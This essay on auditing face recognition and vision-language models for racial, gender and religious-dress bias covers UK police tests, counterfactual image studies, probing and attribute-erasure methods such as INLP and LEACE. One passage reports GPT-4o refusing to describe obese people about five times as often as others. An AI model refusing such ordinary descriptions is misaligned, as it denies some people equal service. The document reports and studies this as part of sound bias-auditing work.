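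That interval is wide because the volunteers supplied about ten photographs each. If the roughly 590 searches for Black women had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points, but the laboratory reported 2.6. The false alarms were probably concentrated on certain women who resembled someone in the database. An auditor who treated every photograph as a separate person would therefore overstate the precision of the results. Even 401 people are too few to measure the rarest errors.

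Strict thresholds also produced biased results. At 0.90, the software made no false matches but missed 17% of the Black men in the database, 9.5% of the white men and 1% of the Asian men. In a police search, a miss mostly benefits the suspect, but it may let down the victim.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match in a police search harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image, who remains unidentified. The laboratory therefore also counted the top candidates from each group in searches that should have found nobody. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of probes from each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men.

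Police don't search for equal numbers of each group, so the laboratory recalculated the shares as if the probes had matched national arrest figures. Black women then made up 9% of the false candidates and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people being searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of these totals, but the arrest figures behind the calculation put them in a different light:

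| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Part of the imbalance comes from the test database, which held as many Black women as white men. The real database presumably holds many more white men, so more of its false candidates would be white men. A balanced database is good for comparing how an algorithm performs on different groups, but not for predicting who will be wrongly suspected in practice.

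The test also can't be used to predict how many false alarms police searches would produce. The police database is about a hundred times as large as the laboratory's. If comparisons were independent, a false positive rate of 2.7% with 180,000 images would rise to about 94% with 19 million. The real rate could be much lower, since blurred pictures tend to get low scores against everyone and comparisons between faces aren't independent. But the laboratory's 990 false alarms in 10,000 searches for Black women came from good photographs and a small database, so there is no reason to treat that figure as an upper limit.

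### The threshold that went up and came down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to council documents, the change had significantly reduced the effect of bias across race, age and gender but had damaged "operational effectiveness".

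In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the reversal was made to protect the public and that reissued training and guidance would guard against the bias. This argument has some weight, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost only about 7% of the true matches. Either most of the lists that disappeared contained only wrong people, or police images are so much worse than the test photographs that many true matches get low scores.

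Scottish figures make the first explanation more likely. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, 81 of 4,006 searches (2%) led to a positive match. If searches elsewhere had the same success rate, 10,000 of them would yield about 200 correct identifications. The higher threshold removed 4,200 candidate lists, so at most one in 21 of those could have led to the right person. This is only a rough check, because the Scottish total combines searches of the police database and a database of child abuse images, and officers may not have recorded every success. The council could settle this by publishing how many of the lost leads were correct.

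The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could not weigh any of this at the time. Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of government answers to Parliament, shows that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and that the final report arrived in April 2025. The ICO heard about the bias only a week or so before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

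By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

### A better algorithm

The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

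The government chose a different supplier, the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and photographs. On Idemia's scale, which is different, every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and falsely matched nobody, so error rates did not differ between groups.

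Differences reappeared outside the gap. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once and found no significant difference, although the difference between Black women and white women would have passed the usual significance test if those two groups had been compared alone. Six groups make 15 pairs, so an auditor who picks the most striking pair after seeing the results will often find a difference that passes the test by chance. At a threshold of 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a significant difference.

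Even so, Idemia's algorithm seems considerably less biased than the old software. At an overall false positive rate of 2%, its rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The old software's were 9.9% and 0.1%, at an overall rate of 2.7%. This comparison matters because high accuracy alone could have explained the lack of differences inside the gap.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test states more accurately that some settings produce no significant variation between groups. That may not hold in practice, because a blurred face from a security camera would probably lower the scores of true matches, and a larger database would raise the highest false ones. The two sets of scores could then overlap, and somebody would again have to choose between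 more misses and more false alarms. The Home Office says it will monitor the service and that police can change the settings nationally, which is sensible but also allows another reversal.

### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate to find out, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp's summary, police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. Searches may not have been counted in the same way for both figures.

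The inspectors found that officers sometimes placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without making enough other checks. Police also failed to record some searches and kept custody images they should have deleted. These findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold, the Home Office's statement that trained staff always review the candidates and look for other evidence. The laboratory had left human review out of its test. If officers don't always check properly, more of the software's bias affects the people on the list, and nobody can count how many were affected without records of the searches.

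### The problem of labels

An audit can only compare groups that somebody has labelled. Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Its six types distinguish lighter skin more finely than darker skin. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and covers darker skin better, but the same person can still look lighter or darker depending on the camera and the light. Two careful annotators may therefore disagree about a photograph.

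The British test let volunteers define their own ethnicity, which avoids guessing from appearance, but it then combined Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds into one group. An American study might use "Asian" mainly for people of East Asian descent, so the two countries' rates for "Asian faces" may describe different people. The British laboratory did not report separate results for its 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, who were too few for a useful comparison.

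None of the categories covers religion. A Muslim volunteer could be Asian, Black or white, so the results can't show whether Muslims were falsely matched more often than other people of the same ethnicity and gender. It would be easy to ask the 401 consenting volunteers their religion. But to label the 180,000 custody images, the police would have to find out the religion of about 116,000 people, or guess it from their names and clothes. The labelled images would also give a company what it needs to train a model to recognise religion, just as Chinese suppliers needed faces labelled by ethnicity to train models to recognise ethnicity. Some people might reasonably prefer that the system go untested for religious bias if testing it means the police keep a record of their face and religion.

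Consent can reduce this problem. Sony AI's FHIBE dataset, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid them, and they can withdraw their images. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so auditors don't have to infer these from a picture. With the dataset, Xiang and colleagues found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced part of the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. But the dataset averages only 24 people per country or territory, so an auditor who also divided them by age and pronouns would have very few people in many groups. Its main categories also don't include religion.

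If hairstyles can affect accuracy, a headscarf or turban might too. Gender Shades, the 2019 NIST study and the two British police tests don't give error rates for people wearing either. The British volunteers could wear sunhats and sunglasses in their informal pictures, but the laboratory did not compare results by headwear. The police standard for custody photographs requires the whole head to be visible, including all the hair, the neck and the ears, so a woman who wears a headscarf would have to take it off. If a street camera later recorded her wearing it, the software would have to match a covered head with an uncovered one. It might miss her, or it might falsely match her more often with other women in headscarves if the database contained any.

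A laboratory could measure both effects by photographing volunteers with and without a head covering, then searching for each version in databases that contained either the covered or the uncovered photograph. Computer-generated faces could supplement the volunteers if the generator changed only the garment.

### What carries over to machines that select people

Live face recognition is closer to autonomous perception systems. It compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers, who may stop anyone it matches. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. London police detained Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for 30 minutes after a false match (Wilding and Boffey). Because a false match here harms the person in front of the camera, an audit needs to compare false-match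 rates across demographic groups of passers-by rather than of people in the database.

Audit results depend just as much on the threshold. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds considered for police use. Such a result applies only to the algorithm and settings tested. Essex Police paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

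An auditor could adapt the method to a guard robot or a weapon by showing it people it should leave alone and counting how many it selects in each group and combination of groups. The number of people it observes would matter, as the size of the database does in a police search. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a machine that assessed 1,000 people independently would have a 63% chance of wrongly selecting at least one. The auditor would also need to test the machine at the threshold operators will use, and retest it whenever they change that threshold. The British case shows how quickly users can undo a correction that gives them fewer results, even when they know its purpose.

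The difference in photographs is a bigger obstacle to applying the British results to drones. Volunteers in the British test usually faced the camera, with about 200 pixels between their eyes, and the photographers retook any picture that was blurred or showed the person blinking. A drone's camera may capture the top of a head through dust. Errors could then depend more on posture, clothing and distance than on the face, so the British results don't show which groups would be worse off.

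The population a weapon encounters can also change faster than the one in a police database, which grows slowly and whose keepers know roughly who is in it. A weapon could move in one day from a town where few people wear a certain garment to one where most do. As in the earlier example, the correlation between the garment and the threat can disappear from one town to the next, so error rates from the first may not hold in the second.

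But the hardest part of the audit to reproduce for a weapon is knowing the correct answer. The laboratory could check every match against a list of names. No such list exists for "fighter" or "threat", and an officer reviewing a target selected by a weapon has no second photograph to compare with the first. An auditor could hire actors, as the laboratory did, and have some play fighters and others civilians, but the test would then measure how well the system recognised the scripted roles. If the scriptwriters believed that fighters wear robes, a system that selected people for their robes would get a perfect score.

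## What can be learned by changing only a person's apparent attribute?

An ordinary bias audit can show that a system makes more errors about one group, but not why. A counterfactual test changes only the person's apparent attribute, for example by adding a headscarf to a picture, and records whether the output changes. FairYield did this with written descriptions of pedestrians. This is harder with pictures, because adding a headscarf to a photograph is less clean than adding a word to a sentence.

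### Why a gap between groups does not reveal its cause

Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that images rarely come with explicit labels for protected attributes. Visual information about the attribute is mixed with everything else in the image, and most labels record only what an annotator perceived. When an auditor sorts photographs by these labels, the groups are likely to also differ in lighting, pose, place and image quality.

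Suppose a guard robot flags 10% of people in dim pictures and 2% of people in bright ones, whatever they wear. If 75% of the pictures of women in headscarves are dim, but only 25% of the pictures of other women are, the robot will flag 8% of the women in headscarves and 4% of the others, even though it doesn't respond to headscarves. An auditor could control for lighting by comparing dim pictures only with other dim ones, but this method works only for differences that somebody has thought to label.

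The counterfactual effect avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves. For *n* people, it is

(1/*n*) Σ [*Yᵢ*(with) − *Yᵢ*(without)],

where *Yᵢ* is 1 if the system flags person *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect, as in a drug trial. Nobody can calculate it directly from ordinary photographs, which show each person in only one version.

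### Faces that differ in one trait

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated versions of faces with different apparent attributes. They wanted to know why software that classifies faces as male or female had made most of its errors on darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades audit. In the audit's photographs of members of parliament, hair length was correlated with skin tone, and almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that treated short hair as a sign of a man would make more mistakes about darker-skinned women even if it ignored skin tone.

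The researchers used a face generator, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. People rated 5,000 generated faces for traits such as age, skin tone and hair length, and the researchers used the ratings to learn how to change one trait at a time by shifting the numbers. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each trait in each picture, so the analysis relied on how a face looked rather than on what the generator was supposed to produce.

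Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers. On a copy of the parliamentary photographs, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all mattered. The experiment suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training data, whereas an engineer who read only the ordinary audit might add more pictures of darker-skinned women.

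The experiment doesn't overturn Gender Shades, because it did not test the commercial products. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, and Amazon's product had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women in the 2019 repeat audit, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the experiment shows that two methods can lead to different explanations for the same classifier's errors.

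Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the idea to face matching. This raised a new difficulty because the people in generated pictures don't exist, so there is no record of whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers therefore asked nine people to judge each of 48,000 pairs, dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, and used the average of the rest as the correct answer.

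This human check also helps detect a possible fault in the generator. If the generator made Black faces that looked more alike than its white faces, a recognition system would confuse them more often even if the system were unbiased. The annotators' similarity ratings did not differ significantly between groups, which makes that explanation less likely. However, the annotators may have shared a bias, because people recognise faces from their own group better, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world.

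The experiment's results on race broadly agreed with those of ordinary audits. All three research models made fewer errors on white faces than on Black or East Asian ones. The results for gender were less consistent. One model did especially badly on Black women when the pose varied, but all three did worst on Black men when age varied. So the British police test's finding that false alarms fall mostly on Black women may not hold for other algorithms. Differences in method may help explain the contrast with the 2020 experiment, since the tasks were different and Liang and colleagues changed whole faces to alter race, not only the skin.

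### Image pairs for vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer open questions about a person, so it can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, collected 57 million responses to 171,000 generated images of people in various occupations, in sets that varied race, gender and physical characteristics. Most responses were harmless, but one model gave "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person. GPT-4o refused to describe obese people 4% to 6% of the time, about five times as often as it refused to describe other people. An auditor could miss rare insults by looking only at average scores, and would miss the difference in refusal rates by discarding refusals.

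Changing a person's apparent gender can shift a model's choice in opposite directions, depending on the question. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 real photographs to make ten combinations of race and gender. The five models they tested tended to choose men when asked who earned more, but women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. A security robot's task is closer to the second question, so a reassuring result on a salary test would be weak evidence about how the robot would behave.

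The most detailed evidence on clothing comes from *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026), which generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one thing at a time, such as hair, glasses, headwear or clothes. Six models then chose between pairs of descriptions such as "honest" and "fraudulent". Clothing style shifted the answers most, and worn or distressed clothes had a larger effect than formal ones. Accessories, a category that appears to consist of headwear, had no significant effect. But none of the 25 judgements was about whether a person was dangerous, and those about honesty and trustworthiness hardly changed whatever the person wore.

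Tests that vary religious dress on the same face are hard to find. *MIRAGE* (2026) changes a single word for an item of clothing, but in text. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) showed 23 models pictures of two people who differed in a characteristic such as religion, then asked questions that the picture couldn't answer, such as which speaker was the science professor, so the right answer was always "unknown". Across seven characteristics, the models gave that answer 29 percentage points less often on average when a picture conveyed the characteristic than when text did. When they picked someone, they chose the person who fit the stereotype about three-quarters of the time.

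Those results make it risky to rely on text tests for a machine with a camera. But they don't isolate the effect of religious dress, because each picture showed two different people, matched on age, gender and race. Annotators checked the pairs for other unintended differences, but two people always differ in some ways.

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, kept the person the same but changed the setting to a church, mosque, synagogue, temple or shrine. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, associated the person with care for others most often at the church, and more with loyalty and sanctity at the Hindu temple and the Shinto shrine. Religious surroundings can change how a model describes someone whose appearance stays the same.

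### A thousand pairs, with and without a headscarf

Suppose that an auditor has 1,000 pictures of different women and makes two versions of each, one with a headscarf and one without. A guard robot's model decides whether to flag each picture, with these invented results:

| | Flagged without headscarf | Not flagged without headscarf |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with headscarf** | 60 | 40 |
| **Not flagged with headscarf** | 12 | 888 |

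The model flags 100 of the pictures with a headscarf and 72 of those without. The effect is (40 − 12) / 1,000, or 2.8 percentage points.

The 948 pairs in which both versions got the same result don't help to show whether this difference is due to chance. If the headscarf made no difference on balance, the other 52 pairs would be like coin tosses, equally likely to fall either way. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

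(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1.

If the attribute had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20, and 15.1 about one time in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1.4 to 4.2 points. An auditor who compared the 100 flags with the 72 as if they came from unrelated people would get a statistic of only about 5.0, because differences between the women would obscure part of the effect.

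Repeated pictures of the same people would weaken the evidence, as in the British police test. If the pairs came from only 250 women, with four pictures of each, and the model treated all four alike, the comparison would really be 10 women against 3, and the statistic would be 3.8, just short of the usual standard. Kolli and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the results for each face before testing them.

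Some models also give different answers to the same picture. The 2026 study by Howard and colleagues checked for this and found that random variation accounted for at least 98% of two models' apparent sensitivity to the setting. Random changes should occur about equally in both directions, so they wouldn't explain an excess of 28, but they could account for all 12 pairs in which only the picture without a headscarf was flagged. Running every picture several times would show how many of the 52 differences persist.

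If the pictures differ only in the headscarf, the result is good evidence that the headscarf is a targeting feature for this model at this threshold. It doesn't show that the model has learned anything about Islam, because the model might be reacting to covered hair or to an outline that was rare in its training data. Covering the face can have the opposite effect. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models gave far fewer harmful labels to people wearing face masks, perhaps because the models had relied on the mouth and nose.

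A third version of each picture, with a woollen hat or hood covering the same area, would help to separate these explanations. The hat or hood should be about as conspicuous as the headscarf, which may be difficult. In *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), people in four regions judged that a hijab changed a woman's appearance more than a different skin tone did. If the hat had the same effect as the headscarf, the engineers would know the problem was covered hair. Even then, women who wear headscarves would be flagged more often on the street if few other people there covered their hair.

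The average can also hide effects that cancel out. If 26 pairs had changed in each direction, the average effect would be zero, although the headscarf might have changed the outcome for 52 women. Kolli and colleagues found opposite effects for multiple piercings, which made the models' judgements slightly less favourable for men and slightly more favourable for women.

A small effect also doesn't mean that the system is safe, because a robot that flagged all 2,000 pictures would have an effect of zero. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight models questions that a face can't answer, about matters such as threat, illness or profession. Llama-3.2-Vision gave an unsupported answer instead of "cannot tell" 99% of the time, yet its rates for different groups were within a percentage point of each other.

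### When the pictures are at fault

A generator often changes more than it should. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, and that making a darker-skinned face look female tended to add earrings. In *They're All Doctors* (2024), one edit left the original hair in every version, and another changed the patient instead of the doctor. A generator used to add a headscarf might also lighten the skin or add a long robe, and any effect of those changes on the model's output would be wrongly attributed to the headscarf.

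Having people rate the other traits, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, lets an auditor discard bad pairs or adjust for the differences. But the auditor can't adjust for a trait nobody rated, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after the ratings were complete. Restricting a headscarf edit to the head and neck, and copying every other pixel from the original, would be safer. Chen and colleagues similarly edited only faces, and they repeated part of their test with a different editing program to check that the results did not depend on the program. Kolli and colleagues could not keep the framing constant when testing clothing. They compared full-body pictures with head-and-shoulders portraits, so some of the large effect of clothing may come from seeing the person's body.

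Edited images may also look artificial, and a model can react to flaws that people barely notice. This is a particular problem if only the headscarf version has been through the generator, because the test then compares an edited picture with an untouched one. The auditor should edit both, perhaps by changing the woman's hairstyle in the version without a headscarf. Balakrishnan and colleagues also removed pictures that their annotators thought looked fake, as did Liang and colleagues. This helps, but it can break up the matched sets. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded more than a quarter of their 8,000 pictures, either because they looked fake or because a trait was ambiguous.

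Results from generated images can also be checked against real photographs. The 2024 study by Howard and colleagues found similar trends in 4,934 real photographs, and all the models produced the most toxic text about Black people. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compared a model's internal response to gender in real and generated pictures. The patterns were closely correlated for construction workers (0.90) but less so for nurses (0.64), based on only ten pictures per condition. These results modestly support using generated images, but neither study tested religious dress.

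However realistic, an image of a headscarf shows a garment and not the wearer's religion. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) warns that showing Muslims only with hijabs or beards is itself a stereotype. Image generators tend to make the problem worse. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that they reduced Christians to a cross, Jews to a kippah and Mormons to a white shirt and tie. An auditor who asks only for "a Muslim woman" will test the generator's depiction of one. It is better to specify the garment, report the result as that garment's effect, and repeat the test with other headscarf styles and with turbans, robes and beards.

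### Trials with real people

Still pictures leave out much of the information a robot or drone uses. A robe moves differently from trousers, and a system that tracks someone through several seconds of video may correct a mistake it made in one frame or make a new one. Simulated video could reproduce some of these effects, but researchers would still have to check it against data from the actual sensors.

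The most direct check is a staged field trial. Volunteers who know the purpose of the test would walk the same route past the machine several times, with and without the garment, in random order. The testers would disable the machine's ability to act but let it record whom it selected. The crash tests in which a car approached a dummy in different outfits followed the same principle. Unlike a dummy, a person may walk more slowly in an unfamiliar robe, so the testers would need to watch for such changes. A woman who wears a headscarf for religious reasons may not want to take it off, so the trial might have to rely on women who are comfortable with or without one.

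Such a trial would probably be too small to detect an effect like the one in the example. With 100 volunteers walking once in each outfit, the testers could expect the robot to flag about four only with the headscarf and one only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recording the model's scores as well as its flags would help, because many scores may shift without crossing the threshold. The trial could also reveal a much larger effect that the pictures had missed. If the robot flagged 30 of the 100 volunteers only when they wore the headscarf, the auditor would have good reason to distrust the picture test.

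### Can anyone switch a religion?

A philosophical objection is that race and religion can't change while everything else stays the same. On this view, race consists partly of where people live, how others treat them and what their ancestors went through, so a tester can't change it separately from the rest of a person's life. Lightening the skin in a photograph of a Black man doesn't show what would have happened if he had been white. The point is even clearer for religion, because a woman doesn't change her beliefs by taking off her headscarf. Howard and colleagues (2024) cite Kohler-Hausmann (2018) and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) on the limits of counterfactual methods.

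Balakrishnan and colleagues reply by distinguishing a person's inner characteristics from what an onlooker perceives. A generated face has no ancestry or beliefs, yet people still see it as male or female, old or young. A camera records only such outward signs, so the test measures how the system responds to them. This seems a good answer for an audit of targeting features, because if adding a headscarf makes a robot flag someone, the headscarf is a targeting feature whatever the wearer believes.

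Showing that a system ignores one sign of religion doesn't show that it ignores religion. Suppose a drone flags anyone who shows at least two of three signs: wearing a headscarf, leaving a certain building, and walking in a group. In pictures of women standing alone on an ordinary street, adding a headscarf would never change the result. An auditor would find the effect only by varying the signs together, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with hair, skin and gender. Testing every combination of three signs requires eight versions of each picture, and ten signs would require 1,024, so someone has to choose which combinations to test.

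An auditor also has to decide which other features to hold constant. Comparing a religious robe with an equally loose coat measures the response to the style of the robe. Comparing the robe with a tight jacket also measures the response to loose clothing, which may be relevant at a checkpoint. The two comparisons can give different results without either being wrong, so an auditor should report both and say which features differed in each.

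## Can the attribute be removed from the model, or shown to play no part?

Researchers can remove an attribute from a model so that the kind of classifier they planned for can't detect it, but a different kind can often recover it. They can also remove the attribute to see whether the model's output changes, though the result is only as reliable as the removal. Both approaches change the model's internal numbers instead of the picture, so neither needs an image generator that can produce, for example, a realistic headscarf.

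### What a probe measures

To find out whether a model's embeddings reveal headscarves, an engineer runs labelled pictures through the model and trains a probe on the results. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the products:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

If the score is above zero, the probe's answer is "headscarf". Training adjusts the probe's weights and *b* but doesn't change the perception model. The engineer then tests the probe on new pictures and compares its accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer. If 90% of the women have no headscarf, a probe that is right 90% of the time may have learned nothing.

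A probe can read information that the rest of the model does not use, as Huang and Chang showed in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025). They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This type of model divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own embedding. They then copied embeddings from the model's run on one image into its run on another to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' embeddings did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were less accurate, yet replacing the same patches' embeddings could change the answer from one to two.

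These were toy images, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a much larger vision-language model working on text problems. One direction in the model's embeddings (a fixed combination of their numbers) very strongly affected the output, yet it distinguished two types of problem with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. So a probe's failure to detect headscarves doesn't show that headscarves have no effect on what a robot does.

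### Removing the information to see what changes

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's embeddings, passing the edited embeddings through the remaining layers and measuring how much the output changes. They tried this on BERT, which predicts words in a text and was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

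| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

Probes could detect where phrases began in BERT, but removing that information did no harm, so BERT apparently didn't need it at that stage. The last column is a control for the damage that any edit might do to a model. In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed property as a separate input and retrained the final step to check that the lost accuracy returned.

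*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, erasing concepts from an embedding before the model's final layers process it. An auditor could erase the concept of a headscarf from a guard robot's embeddings and count how many of its flags change. If none do, headscarves may play no part in its decisions, or the erasure may have left information about them that the robot can still use.

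### Training against an adversary

One way to remove an attribute is to train the model to hide it. The engineer adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the embedding. The model learns to minimise

task loss − *λ* × adversary's loss,

so it benefits from doing its own task well and from making the adversary fail. The number *λ* sets how much the hiding counts.

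Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that beating the adversary isn't enough. Their models predicted the sentiment of Twitter messages, or whether a message mentioned another user, while hiding the writer's race (inferred partly from dialect), gender or age. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49%, where guessing gives 50%. But when they trained a fresh probe of the same design on the finished embeddings, it reached 56%. The other combinations also leaked:

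| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh probe, no adversarial training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The model had probably learned to evade one particular adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the model changed. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. An auditor should therefore disregard the adversary's score and train new probes after the model is finished.

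### Projecting the attribute away

An engineer can also edit the embeddings of a finished model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which starts by training a linear probe for the attribute. If *w* is the probe's list of weights, the method subtracts the part of each embedding *x* that lies along *w*:

*x*′ = *x* − [(*w*·*x*) / (*w*·*w*)] *w*.

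The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The probe now gives every embedding the same score. A new probe may find another direction, so the engineer repeats the process until no linear probe predicts the attribute better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on embeddings of words that a language model associates with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can combine an embedding's numbers in more complicated ways, still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a later paper on text, found that a single projection based on the groups' averages gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the embeddings less.

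Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a person's group if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. A constant guess gives everyone the same answer, such as "a 20% chance of a headscarf". The average of a linear score over a group depends only on the group's mean embedding, so equal means give every group the same average score. The theorem measures success by convex losses, for which varying the scores within a group never lowers its average loss, so a classifier can't do better than giving everyone the shared average. If the means differ, a classifier can reduce a standard loss by shifting its scores slightly along the difference.

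LEACE makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the mean embedding of everyone in the data, so *x* − *μ* is how one person differs from the average. *W* rescales the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the part in the directions correlated with group membership. With two groups, there is only one such direction. *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original embedding.

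Suppose each woman's embedding consists of two uncorrelated numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so *W* changes nothing. Half the women wear headscarves, and their embeddings average 0.6 on the first number, while the other women's average −0.6. Both groups average 0 on the second number. *P* then keeps only the first number, and LEACE changes an embedding of (0.9, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). This deletes everything the first number encoded about the woman, whether or not it had to do with headscarves.

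### Four points that defeat a linear eraser

Groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each person is described by two numbers. The first is 1 for a covered head and −1 for a bare one, and the second is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Each group is half men and half women, but only the men cover their heads in group A, and only the women do in group B. Then half of group A lies at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of group B lies at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1).

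Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so a classifier that can multiply them identifies the group perfectly.

A machine that applies a threshold to a linear score can still treat these groups differently. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for everyone in A and either 2 or −2 for people in B. The average is 0 in both groups, as the theorem requires. But a machine that flags scores above 1 would flag every woman in B, because they all cover their heads, and nobody in A.

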